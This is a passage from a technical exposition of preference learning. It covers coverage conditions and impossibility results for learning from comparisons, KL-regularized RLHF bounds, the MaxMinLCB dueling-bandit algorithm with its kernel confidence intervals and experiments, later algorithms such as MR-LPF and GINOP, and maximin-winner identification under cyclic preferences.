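Now suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 and C beats B with probability 0.8, and again nobody has compared A with C. Without further assumptions, the limit of 0.25 still holds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two known probabilities determine the missing one. A's odds against B are 9 to 1 and C's are 4 to 1, so A's odds against C are 9 to 4, a win probability of about 0.69. With 1,000 comparisons of each observed pair, an approximate 95% interval for the inferred probability is 0.63 to 0.74.

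The exact figure depends on the logistic curve, and the normal curve gives 0.67 instead. But any model in which the win probability is a strictly increasing function of the utility difference must place A above C and C above B. A's chance of beating C then lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so A is the maximin winner. With 100 options, comparing B with each of the others would connect them all, using 99 pairs instead of 4,950.

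This is why results that assume a utility can require only single-policy coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study language-model data in which both responses come independently from a reference policy μ. They measure how well the data cover a policy π by the average of π(y)/μ(y) when π generates the response y. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a chi-squared term to the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty in direct preference optimization, and this term grows with the coverage coefficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The error of methods without pessimism typically depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

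In a summarization test with a small language model, GPT-4o judged each method's summaries against a baseline. With a weak penalty and four passes through the data, direct preference optimization won 0.5% of comparisons and the chi-squared method won 51.6%. With a more standard penalty and a single pass, they won 55.8% and 56.5%, a difference within the noise. So the chi-squared method's protection mattered most when training pushed the model further beyond what the data could support.

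Assuming a utility removes the need to have seen every duel, but the data must still be informative about the good responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for any method that uses only comparisons of a base policy's responses. In the worst case under the Bradley-Terry model, once the data set is large enough, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target policy and the learned one falls no faster than C/n, where C is the paper's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the base policy's parameters and the target's. A learner that can collect new comparisons from its policy as it improves is not limited to this rate.

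### Impossibility results without a utility

Cui and Du proved the corresponding result for two-player games in general. In their simplest example, each player has two moves, and the data cover three of the four combinations. Two games differ only in the payoff for the missing combination, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The games have different equilibria, and no algorithm can bring the sum of the two players' shortfalls below 0.25 in both, however much data it has.

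Cui and Du conclude that unilateral coverage is the minimal condition for learning an equilibrium, meaning that it is sufficient and no weaker condition is. A sufficient condition here must guarantee learning in every game that satisfies it, so a learner may still succeed in some games when one pair is missing. Cui and Du also note that other minimal conditions could exist, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs.

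For a game with one move per player and K options each, the error of their pessimistic algorithm is of order K√(C/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is the unilateral coverage coefficient. If the second player sees the first player's move before replying, the factor K disappears, because such games always have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The maximin winner is the right choice in this sequential setting. The same two games show that this setting still requires unilateral coverage.

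Huang and colleagues observe that Cui and Du's example is not a preference problem, because it does not satisfy P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, and they prove that adding this symmetry does not help. They construct two preference problems, each with a von Neumann winner whose single-policy coverage coefficient is at most 2. Even when the learner knows that one of the two preference tables is correct, every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the problems, for every n. Their gap uses a scale from −1 to +1 and counts the shortfall once for each player, so this corresponds to an average worst-case win probability of at most 0.469 instead of 0.5.

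Their theorem covers a case that the two worlds above leave out, in which both responses come independently from one policy. Two responses that each appear often are then also compared often, so a gap like the one between A and C cannot arise. The problem comes instead from a response that rarely appears. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and that A and B each beat the other half the time. In one world, A beats C with probability 0.75 and C always beats B. In the other, B beats C with probability 0.75 and C always beats A.

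A is a von Neumann winner in the first world and B in the second, both with a coverage coefficient of 2. A policy's win probabilities against C average 0.375 + 0.125c across the two worlds, where c is the probability it gives to C. It beats the better of A and B with probability 0.5 − 0.25c. The best compromise is c = 1/3, which guarantees a win probability of only 0.417. If the learner must give a single response, its best choice is C, which never appears in the data and guarantees 0.25.

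A somewhat weaker requirement than unilateral coverage can be enough. Huang and colleagues give a self-play version of their method whose error falls as 1/√n if, for any policy the learner might choose, the data cover some reply nearly as strong as the strongest one. In the example just given, the data contain no such substitute for C. We cannot tell from the data alone whether this condition holds, because a rival that never appears may be much stronger than all those that do.

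### Pessimism with a fitted preference model

A language model has far too many possible responses to list every pair in a table, so the learner has to generalize from the comparisons it has. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give a pessimistic algorithm for this setting, Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback (PELHF), which does not assume a utility. Its objective is the game with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength τ for moving away from a starting policy. The algorithm starts with a finite class of preference models, each assigning a win probability to every pair of responses for every prompt.

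1. It finds the model P̂ in the class that makes the observed comparisons most likely.
2. It keeps every model whose predictions on the observed pairs are close to P̂'s. The limit is a total squared difference of log(N/δ), where N is the number of models in the class.
3. It scores each policy by its lowest penalized payoff over all rival policies and all the models it kept.
4. It returns the policy with the highest score.

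If the class contains the true preference model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case penalized payoff of this policy is within

4 √(2C log(N/δ)/n)

of the best possible. With a million models, δ = 0.05 and C = 10, a loss of at most 0.05 takes about 2.15 million comparisons, and this number is proportional to C.

The coverage coefficient C measures how wrong a model could be about the equilibrium policy's duels while still fitting the data. It is the largest value of a ratio over all rival policies and all models in the class. The numerator is the squared difference between the model's and P̂'s predictions of the equilibrium policy's average win probability against the rival. The denominator is the mean squared difference between their predictions on the data. Ye and colleagues note that the maximum over rivals makes C a form of unilateral coverage.

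Under this definition, coverage depends on the assumed models as well as on the comparisons. If the class contains both worlds from the two-world example, those two models agree on all the data but disagree about A against C, so the ratio is infinite. If the class contains only Bradley-Terry models with a bounded range of utilities, two models that agree on A–B and B–C must also agree on A–C. This utility assumption keeps the ratio finite with the same data.

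Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models. They cite an earlier training run in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, over e^25 (about 70 billion) times the probability that the initial policy did. They also considered using the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model to collect data for training the 2-billion-parameter version. On 15,000 prompts, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two was 456.4. They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and turn to methods that collect new comparisons during training.

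These figures are strong evidence that the collected responses are not the ones the trained model will give, but weaker evidence about C itself. A density ratio counts two responses that differ by a comma as unrelated, while a preference model may predict nearly the same result for both. Kim and colleagues make this point about their own coefficient, which can be much smaller than the largest density ratio. Nobody appears to have measured C for a real preference model, which would require searching over all the models that fit the data and all possible rivals.

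### Whether a penalty toward the starting policy helps

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, because of the penalty, every candidate for the equilibrium gives each response between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its probability under the starting policy. They report that the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε is then proportional to 1/ε, under general preferences and with only single-policy coverage. Their learner uses the fitted preferences directly, without lower bounds.

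This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the game without a penalty. The penalty shrinks the difference between the two kinds of coverage. The probabilities that any two candidate policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/τ), so data that cover one policy also cover the others, up to that factor. The best reply to any policy in the penalized game has the same bounded form. If both responses in each pair come independently from the starting policy, any pair of responses is at most e^(2/τ) times as likely in a duel between the equilibrium policy and such a reply as it is in the data.

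The pessimistic proof requires little more than this. Zhang and colleagues show that the error reduces to one term: how much the learner underestimates the equilibrium policy's payoff against the reply that looks strongest under its pessimistic estimate. Their own method does not use pessimism, and its error bound is proportional to (1/τ + 1/τ³)C/n, where C is again a unilateral coverage coefficient. The bound therefore grows quickly as the penalty weakens.

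| Penalty strength τ | Largest density ratio for one response, e^(1/τ) | Largest density ratio for a pair, e^(2/τ) | Factor 1/τ + 1/τ³ in the bound of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,000 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 490 million | 1,010 |

So coverage is automatic for data from the starting policy, but at τ = 0.1 the automatic limit is too large to be useful in practice. The limit also does not apply when a different model supplies the responses, as in the Gemma example. Partly for this reason, Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty, which at strength 0.1 limits the ratio for one response to roughly 11 instead of 22,000.

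A penalty also cannot make up for a pair missing from the data. Suppose the data in the original two worlds cover only A–B and B–C, and the starting policy gives each option a third of the time. At τ = 0.1, a learner that knew which world it was in could guarantee a penalized payoff of 0.5, but without that knowledge no policy guarantees more than about 0.32 in both worlds. This loss doesn't shrink as n grows, even though every option is well covered. A result that needs only single-policy coverage must therefore rely on how the pairs arise, for example through independent draws, or on a preference model that links them.

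Two related papers extend the idea. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, a 2026 paper on learning from rewards, assumes coverage of only the penalized optimal policy. That policy and its coverage coefficient both change with τ. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) proves an error bound of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, for games in which several players have separate payoffs, again without confidence-based penalties.

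The penalty makes the data requirement easier to meet partly by lowering the guaranteed win rate against rivals far from the starting policy. A smaller τ lowers that win rate less, but at τ = 0.01 the limit on the density ratio for a pair rises to e^200.

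## MaxMinLCB: choosing which pair to compare next

A learner that can choose its own comparisons can go and collect the ones its data lack. But every comparison puts two options in front of somebody, and a search engine that keeps testing poor rankings serves its users badly while it learns. The learner therefore wants pairs that are informative and that also consist of good options. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, propose an algorithm for this, MaxMinLCB, which applies the maximin rule to lower confidence bounds and picks both options of a pair together. (The leader-follower game for language models that Pásztor and colleagues published a year later has the same order of moves.)

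The algorithm assumes a Bradley-Terry utility, so P(i,j) = s(u(i) − u(j)), where s(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The option with the highest utility, x*, is then both the Condorcet winner and the maximin winner, and regret is measured against it. An option's shortfall is the probability that x* beats it, minus 1/2. Each round adds the average shortfall of the two compared options to the dueling regret, so it adds at most 1/2. Some papers instead use lost utility, which is u(x*) minus the average utility of the two options. If utilities range from −5 to 5, lost utility is between 4 and 20 times the dueling regret, so keeping one low also keeps the other low.

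### How the algorithm picks a pair

As before, the learner has a lower bound L(i,j) and a half-width h(i,j) for every pair, so the upper bound is L(i,j) + 2h(i,j). Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner forms the plausible set, which contains every option whose upper bound against every rival is at least 1/2. An option is missing from the set only if the intervals show that some rival beats it.
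2. A "Leader" picks the plausible option x whose lowest value of L(x,y), over all plausible replies y, is highest.
3. A "Follower" picks the reply y that gives this lowest value.
4. The judge compares x with y, and the learner updates its estimates, its half-widths and the plausible set.

The Leader uses the same rule as a learner with a fixed data set, but considers only plausible options. The Follower then picks the opponent that limits the Leader's certified value, and the two are compared next.

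Suppose A beats B with probability 0.60, B beats C with probability 0.61 and A beats C with probability 0.70, which fits a Bradley-Terry utility. Suppose also that the estimates happen to be exact, with half-widths of 0.12 for A–B, 0.27 for B–C and 0.25 for A–C.

| Option | Lower bound against A | Lower bound against B | Lower bound against C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
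| B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

All three options are plausible. The Leader picks A and the Follower picks C. B's estimated chance of beating A is 40%, and C's is only 30%. But C's confidence interval extends up to 55%, while B's stops at 52%.

L(x,y), the lower bound on x's chance of beating y, equals 1 minus the upper bound on y's chance of beating x, so the same bound is cautious about x and optimistic about y. The Leader judges x by the worst result consistent with the data, while the Follower looks for the reply with the best result consistent with the data. An option with little data against x has a wide interval, which makes the Follower more likely to choose it.

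The duel between A and C adds 0.10 to the regret. A learner that always compared the most uncertain pair would choose B and C, adding 0.15. One that always compared the two options with the highest estimates would choose A and B, adding only 0.05, but it might never determine whether C is better than its estimate.

Once the half-width for A–C falls below 0.20, C's upper bound against A is below 1/2, so the learner drops C from the plausible set. It then compares A with B until the half-width for A–B falls below 0.10, and drops B too. From then on it compares A with itself, which adds no regret. Except in ties, the Follower picks the same option as the Leader only when no other plausible option is left.

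### What a kernel adds

A separate interval for each pair would be useless with a continuum of options, because the learner would never see most pairs. Pásztor and colleagues instead use a kernel, a function k(x,y) that measures how similar two options are. The model allows utilities that are weighted sums of such similarities, u(x) = α₁k(x,x₁) + α₂k(x,x₂) + …, and limits of such sums. The utility's norm ‖u‖ measures how large and how uneven the function is, and the learner must know an upper bound B on the norm.

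The bound on the norm is what lets the learner draw conclusions about options it has never tried, since

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ B √(k(x,x) + k(y,y) − 2k(x,y)).

If every option has similarity 1 to itself, two options have similarity 0.98 and B = 3, their utilities differ by at most 0.6.

The derivation starts with an easier problem, in which the learner compares every option with a null option whose utility is known to be 0. Option x then wins with probability s(u(x)), so each result is direct evidence about u(x). With result r = 1 for a win and r = 0 for a loss, the learner fits the utility û that minimizes

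−Σ [r log s(u(x)) + (1 − r) log(1 − s(u(x)))] + (λ/2)‖u‖²,

where the sum runs over the observations so far. The first part is the logistic loss, which is large when the fit gave a low probability to what happened. The second part, with strength λ, favours utilities with a small norm. Although the choice is among infinitely many functions, the minimizer after t observations is a weighted sum of t similarities, so the computer only has to find t weights.

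The interval for option x's win probability is s(û(x)) ± β σ(x). The term σ(x) measures how much remains unknown about x:

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λκI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Here k_t(x) lists the similarities of x to the t options tried so far, K_t is the table of similarities among those options, and I is the identity matrix. The more often the learner has tried options similar to x, the smaller σ(x) is. The multiplier, with the logistic curve's steepest slope of 1/4 filled in, is

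β = B + ½ √((2κ/λ)(γ + log(1/δ))),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The information gain γ is the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/(λκ)) over all possible sets of t options, and it measures how much t observations could reveal about u. It grows slowly if the kernel makes most options alike, since new observations then mostly repeat what the learner knows. The constant κ is again the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the range of possible utilities.

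With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals hold for every option in every round. The learner can therefore choose each comparison based on earlier results. A Hoeffding interval for a number of duels fixed in advance does not allow this.

### Removing the null option

Real comparisons have no option with a known utility. Pásztor and colleagues remove it by treating a pair of options as a single object and measuring the similarity of two pairs with a "dueling kernel":

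k_D((x,y),(x′,y′)) = k(x,x′) + k(y,y′) − k(x,y′) − k(y,x′).

If k is the covariance between utilities, then k_D is the covariance between utility differences. Adding a constant to every value of k leaves k_D unchanged, because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. The unknown overall level of the utility therefore does not affect the widths, and the learner needs no reference reward. Every value of k_D involving a pair (x,x) is zero, so that pair's half-width is zero and its win probability is exactly 1/2.

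With this kernel, the earlier fit and intervals apply to pairs without further changes. (The paper also assumes that the kernel's basis functions average to zero, which fixes the arbitrary constant in u. The intervals hold without this assumption, because the norm of the utility differences is never larger than the norm of u.) Since κ must now cover differences between utilities, it can be much larger than in the problem with the null option.

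Duels between A and B and between B and C also give the learner information about A against C. The difference u(A) − u(C) is the sum of u(A) − u(B) and u(B) − u(C), so σ(A,C) is at most σ(A,B) + σ(B,C). If no utility u underlies the preferences, this step leads the learner to false conclusions, as with any Bradley-Terry fit.

How wide are these intervals? If the learner has compared one pair n times and nothing else, and n is large, the half-width comes to about

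κ √((γ + log(1/δ))/(2n)) + B √(λκ/n).

For the same pair, the kernel interval is wider than the Hoeffding interval by a factor of at least roughly κ, where κ ≥ 4. But it also applies to pairs that have never been compared, and it stays valid however the learner chose its duels.

### The regret guarantee

Theorem 6 of the paper gives a bound on dueling regret that holds in all rounds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

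regret after T rounds ≤ C β √(γT), which is of order γ√T,

where C depends on κ and λ. The theorem requires that the win probabilities follow a Bradley-Terry utility, that the learner knows the right kernel and a valid B, and that it solves the Leader's and Follower's problems exactly. It says nothing about cyclic preferences, since no utility produces them.

The proof bounds the regret of each round by the half-width of the confidence interval for the pair compared in that round. Let x be the Leader's option, y the Follower's reply and h = h(x,y) the half-width for that pair, and suppose that every interval contains its true value.

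1. x* is plausible, because it beats or ties every rival and its upper bounds are at least its true win probabilities.
2. So the Follower could have picked x*. It picked y instead, which means L(x,y) ≤ L(x,x*) ≤ P(x,x*).
3. x is plausible, so its upper bound against y, L(x,y) + 2h, is at least 1/2. Together with step 2, this gives P(x,x*) ≥ 1/2 − 2h. The shortfall of x is at most 2h.
4. The Follower could also have copied x, so L(x,y) ≤ 1/2 and P(x,y) ≤ 1/2 + 2h. This means that y is not much worse than x.
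5. Under the logistic curve, the shortfall of y against x* is at most the shortfall of x against x* plus the shortfall of y against x. (If y is better than x, its shortfall is smaller than that of x.) The shortfall of y is therefore at most 4h.

The regret in a round is at most the average of 2h and 4h, which is 3h. Large half-widths can't persist, because each comparison of an uncertain pair reduces the uncertainty about it. By a standard argument, the values of σ over T rounds add up to at most a constant times √(γT). Multiplying this bound by β, which grows with √γ, gives a bound on total regret that grows as γ√T.

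These steps differ from the published proof in two places. In one of its two cases, that proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction when it compares h with the half-width of x against x*, a comparison that Steps 2 and 3 avoid. For the Follower's option, Pásztor and colleagues convert win probabilities into utilities and back, which makes their bound for one round (2 + κ/2)h instead of 3h. Their regret bound therefore grows with κ², while the one derived above grows with κ.

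The five steps require only that x is plausible and that y is the Follower's reply to it. They don't use the Leader's maximization, so a Leader that picked a plausible option at random would have the same guarantee. The reason to prefer the Leader's rule must come from experiments.

The plausible set is awkward to compute when there are very many options. Pásztor and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the guarantee still holds if both players choose from all options. Without the set, step 3 fails. Suppose every pair had a separate interval, and the learner had good data on B against A and against C but none on A against C. Even if A were the best option, its lowest bound would be poor because that data is missing, so the Leader might pick B every time and A might never be compared with C. The plausible set prevents this by dropping B once A clearly beats it. A shared utility also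 helps because duels with B then narrow the interval for A against C, which may be why the conjecture is true, if it is.

### The experiments

Pásztor and colleagues compared six algorithms on eight tasks. Seven tasks used standard test functions from optimization, with utilities scaled to between −3 and 3 and a grid of 100 options. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They simulated the result of each duel using the Bradley-Terry model. MaxMinLCB ran without the plausible set and chose each pair by searching all combinations.

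The eighth task uses Yelp data on 275 Philadelphia restaurants with at least 500 reviews each, and on 20 users who had each reviewed at least 90 restaurants. A list of 32 numbers, computed from the text of the reviews, describes each restaurant. The learner looks for the best restaurant for one user at a time. The user's star ratings serve as utilities, and no user was asked to compare restaurants. The data contain only 2,563 reviews for the 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant, so a statistical method had to fill in more than half of the ratings.

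All six algorithms use the same form of confidence sets, and they differ in how they pick the pair. Three of them give the second option to the same kind of Follower as MaxMinLCB, which picks the option with the highest upper bound against the first:

- MultiSBM takes as its first option the second option of the previous round.
- RUCB draws its first option at random from the plausible set.
- Doubler draws its first option from those it played in an earlier batch of rounds.

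MaxInP compares the most uncertain pair of plausible options. IDS starts from the option with the highest estimated utility and looks for an informative partner.

| Task | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | RUCB | Doubler | IDS | MaxInP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 101 ± 14 | 114 ± 9 | 163 ± 22 | 340 ± 2 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 106 ± 6 | 136 ± 4 | 128 ± 5 | 136 ± 6 |
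| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 58 ± 7 | 44 ± 12 | 58 ± 13 | 109 ± 2 |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 84 ± 0.7 | 72 ± 2 | 111 ± 9 | 120 ± 1 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 213 ± 40 | 154 ± 4 | 141 ± 12 | 230 ± 34 |
| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 200 ± 28 | 154 ± 3 | 132 ± 15 | 204 ± 20 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 269 ± 46 | 183 ± 11 | 188 ± 21 | 260 ± 40 |
| Yelp | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 214 ± 22 | 263 ± 28 | 255 ± 22 | 409 ± 15 |

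The table shows total dueling regret with standard errors. MaxMinLCB has the lowest mean on four of the eight tasks: Ackley, Eggholder, Michalewicz and Yelp. These figures don't support the claim by Pásztor and colleagues that it "consistently outperforms the baselines". In their own table, MultiSBM and RUCB tie for the lowest mean on Matyas, where IDS comes fourth, and MultiSBM has the lowest on Branin, but they name IDS as the winner on Matyas and RUCB on Branin.

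MultiSBM is the closest competitor, with an average regret of 114 over the eight tasks, compared with 110 for MaxMinLCB. MaxMinLCB has lower regret than MultiSBM on four tasks, but the difference is large compared with the standard errors only on Ackley and Eggholder. Both functions have many local peaks, and Pásztor and colleagues suggest that MaxMinLCB suits such difficult problems. The results on Michalewicz and Yelp also fit this suggestion, but the result on Hölder, which Pásztor and colleagues also class as difficult, doesn't.

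The comparison with RUCB is the best evidence for the Leader's rule, because choosing the first option deliberately instead of at random reduced regret on six of the eight tasks. Pásztor and colleagues prove a regret bound for MaxInP that has the same order as MaxMinLCB's and a smaller constant, but MaxInP's regret is about twice as high on average, so a smaller bound does not guarantee lower regret in practice.

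A separate experiment tested the confidence sets using feedback from comparisons with the null option. The logistic intervals gave lower regret than the alternatives on four of the seven test functions. On the other three (Branin, Eggholder and Michalewicz), an older method that fits the win probabilities by ordinary regression did better.

The experiments do not test the intervals that the theorem requires. With utilities from −3 to 3, κ is about 405. Under the theorem's formula, a learner that compared only one pair would need about 19 million duels to bring its half-width down to 0.1 at the experiments' δ of 0.1, even if γ and the term with B were zero. The actual number is several times larger. Under Hoeffding's formula, 150 would be enough. In the tests with the null option, Pásztor and colleagues set β to 1 instead of computing it. They also tuned B separately for each algorithm, trying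 only 1, 2 and 3. Under the radial kernel they describe, a utility ranging from −3 to 3 has a norm of at least 6/√2, or about 4.2, so all three values are too small to satisfy the theorem's condition on the test functions.

### Getting rid of κ

The constant κ is large because it describes the most lopsided duel possible. The inverse of the logistic curve's slope is about 4 when two options are nearly equal, but exceeds 22,000 when one is better by 10 units of utility. A learner that is making progress compares good options with each other, so most of its duels are between nearly equal options, and using the worst-case constant for every duel is wasteful.

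*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) removes κ from the main term of the bound by grouping duels into long rounds. Within a round, its algorithm, MR-LPF, always compares the most uncertain pair of remaining options. At the end of the round, it discards every option whose upper bound against some rival is below 1/2. For 2,000 duels, the paper's formula gives rounds of 45, 300, 775 and 880. The full κ enters the width only in the first round. After that, if the total number of duels is large enough, the remaining options are close enough together that a constant of 6 can replace κ.

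The rounds also reduce the regret bound's dependence on γ. Which pair is most uncertain depends on the earlier pairs but not on their results. This makes the results within a round independent of the choice of pairs, so the intervals can be narrower by a factor of about √γ. The regret bound becomes √(γT), apart from logarithmic factors, one of which depends on the number of options.

This matters most for kernels that allow rough utilities. For the Matérn kernel, a common choice with adjustable smoothness ν, the information gain in d dimensions grows roughly as T^(d/(2ν + d)).

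| Kernel | Growth of MaxMinLCB's bound, γ√T | Growth of MR-LPF's bound, √(γT) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | T^0.50, times logarithms | T^0.50, times logarithms |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5, d = 2 | T^0.79 | T^0.64 |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5, d = 2 | T^0.90 | T^0.70 |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5, d = 6 | T^1.17 | T^0.83 |

A regret bound that grows at least as fast as T is uninformative, because no learner's regret can exceed T/2. Pásztor and colleagues state that their bound is sublinear for the Matérn kernel, but this is true only if ν is greater than d/2. MR-LPF's bound is sublinear for every ν.

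Kayal and colleagues conclude that a learner needs about as many comparisons as it would need numerical scores to find a nearly optimal option. The number of comparisons in their bound matches a known lower limit for learning from scores. They call this match an informal justification because the lower limit assumes Gaussian noise in the scores, which is not the noise that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. In their experiments, averaged over 60 runs, MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on random smooth functions, on Ackley and on the same Yelp data. MR-LPF's regret stays high during the first rounds and drops sharply whenever it discards options. It also must know the total number of duels in advance to set the round lengths, whereas MaxMinLCB can stop at any time.

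A later result is more general. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, allow any class of bounded utility functions, including neural networks. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps every function in the class that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, û. It then picks the pair x, y that maximizes

û(x) + û(y) + ω(x,y),

where ω(x,y) is the largest disagreement among the functions it kept about the difference u(x) − u(y). Like MaxMinLCB, it wants good options about which it is uncertain, but neither option plays a separate role. The pair it picks must score at least as high as x* paired with x and as x* paired with y. Adding these two inequalities shows that the utility lost in a round is at most ω(x,y).

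The bound on GINOP's total lost utility has two parts. The main part grows with √T and contains the slope of the logistic curve at an even match, 1/4, where earlier bounds contain κ. The second part is proportional to κ but grows only logarithmically in T when the utility is linear in d features. In that case the bound is of order

2d√T + κd³,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards, and the main part does match the best possible order for linear utilities. But the second part can dominate for a very long time. With 10 features and utilities between −5 and 5, the two parts are equal only after about 1.2 trillion rounds. With utilities between −1 and 1, it takes about 230,000.

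For kernels, Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that both complexity measures in their bound are of order γ. The bound then becomes γ√T + κγ³, so GINOP improves on MaxMinLCB in its dependence on κ, but not in the main term's dependence on γ. MR-LPF still has the better rate for rough kernels if the number of options is finite and not enormous.

In a test on the Ackley function with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, GINOP had lower regret than MaxMinLCB, and MR-LPF came close to GINOP. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the older algorithms' higher regret to the κ in their confidence widths, which makes them explore for too long. That explanation is plausible given how wide the intervals in MaxMinLCB's theorem are. If it is right, the result may reflect the widths more than the Leader-Follower rule. The rule did well on the same function when Pásztor and colleagues gave every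 algorithm the same form of intervals and tuned each one.

Researchers have also begun to apply kernels to longer tasks, in which the judge compares two whole sequences of actions. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm with sublinear regret for this setting. It is an open question whether the regret bound can reach the best possible order. The only known method for reaching it divides the set of options into small regions, which does not work when one answer covers an entire sequence.

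## Learning the maximin winner when preferences may cycle

MaxMinLCB's regret guarantee does not cover cyclic preferences. Dropping the hidden utility and keeping a separate confidence interval for each pair, with a Leader and a Follower choosing as before, does not work in the three-group population, where A is the maximin winner with a value of 0.40.

### Why a cautious Leader gets stuck

In the earlier example of uneven data, A and B have been compared 1,000 times, B and C 1,000 times, and A and C only 25 times, and the estimates are exact. Without a plausible set, the Leader picks B and the Follower replies with A. Their duels raise B's certified value from 0.30 towards 0.35 but leave A's at 0.09 and C's at 0.20, so every later duel is also between B and A, and A is never compared with C again.

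As long as the confidence intervals contain the true preference probabilities, B's lower bound against A stays above 0.25, so B remains the Leader despite sampling error.

The plausible set changes the outcome but does not solve the problem. A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, so only A is left in the set, and the learner plays A against itself from then on. A happens to be the right answer, but the learner would do the same if A's true chance of beating C were 0.10, which 25 comparisons cannot rule out. B would then be the maximin winner, with a worst case of 0.35.

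More data makes the problem worse by emptying the plausible set. With 1,000 comparisons of every pair, the upper bounds are 0.45 for A against C, 0.40 for B against A, and 0.30 for C against B. Every option then has a rival that clearly beats it, so the Leader has nothing to choose from. The set is already empty with 240 comparisons of each pair. Pásztor and colleagues never face this case because, under their assumption, the option with the highest utility stays in the set. If the intervals hold, the learner can conclude from an empty set that no utility fits the preferences.

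The remedy is to make the Leader more optimistic by having it score each option i by its lowest upper bound, min over j of U(i,j), and pick the option with the highest score. On the uneven data, A scores 0.50, B 0.40 and C 0.30. The Leader picks A and the Follower replies with C, so the learner gets the missing comparison between A and C.

This works for any preference matrix, with or without a cycle, and the proof is short. Let x be the Leader's option, y the reply with the lowest lower bound against x, and h the half-width of the confidence interval for that pair. Suppose every interval contains its true value.

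1. The maximin winner's optimistic score is at least v, so x's score is at least v too, and U(x,y) ≥ v.
2. x's true worst case is at least L(x,y), which equals U(x,y) − 2h.
3. Therefore w(x) ≥ v − 2h.

If x's worst case is Δ below v, the half-width must still be at least Δ/2. The half-width after n comparisons is √(β/(2n)), where β is a logarithmic term that grows slowly to keep the intervals valid however the learner chooses its duels. The pair can therefore have had at most 2β/Δ² comparisons. B's worst case is 0.05 below v, so its limit is 800β comparisons with each rival. At β = 5.5, B can lead at most about 4,400 duels against each of A and C.

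The guarantee covers only the Leader's option. The Follower's option can be much worse, and in a cycle the learner never settles on comparing one option with itself. In the three-group population, it eventually compares A with C in nearly every round, so about half the responses people see are C, and the learner needs a rule for when to stop comparing.

### Finding the maximin winner and stopping

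*Maximin Action Identification* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen, 2016) provides such a rule. It was motivated by game-playing programs that estimate the value of a move by playing out many random games. One player picks action i, the opponent sees it and replies with j, and the first player wins with an unknown probability. The learner wants the action with the highest chance of winning against the opponent's best reply. During learning, it picks both actions, so it needs no real opponent.

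Their algorithm, Maximin-LUCB or M-LUCB, makes two comparisons per round. In terms of preferences, a round goes as follows.

1. For each option i, find the rival c(i) with the lowest lower bound L(i,j).
2. Find the option î whose lowest estimated win probability is highest.
3. Compare î with c(î).
4. Among all the other options i, find the one with the highest upper bound against its own c(i), and compare that pair.
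5. Stop if î's lower bound in the first pair exceeds the other option's upper bound in the second, and return î. A designer who accepts a loss of up to ε can stop when the first bound is within ε of the second.

The learner is optimistic in step 4, where it looks for the challenger that could still turn out to be best. On the uneven data, î is A and the learner compares A with C. The strongest challenger is B, whose worst rival is A, so the learner also compares B with A. It stops when the half-widths for A–C and A–B add to less than 0.05, the gap between 0.40 and 0.35. With exact estimates and β = 5.5, that takes about 4,400 comparisons of each pair, or 8,800 in all.

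The stopping rule picks the true maximin winner if every confidence interval contains its true value. In that case, î's true worst case is at least its lowest lower bound. Every other option has an upper bound below that value against at least one rival, so its true worst case is lower than î's.

How many comparisons the algorithm needs depends on two kinds of gap. Let m be the midpoint between v and the second-best worst case. Garivier and colleagues define

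H = Σ 1 / max[(w(i) − m)², (P(i,j) − w(i))²],

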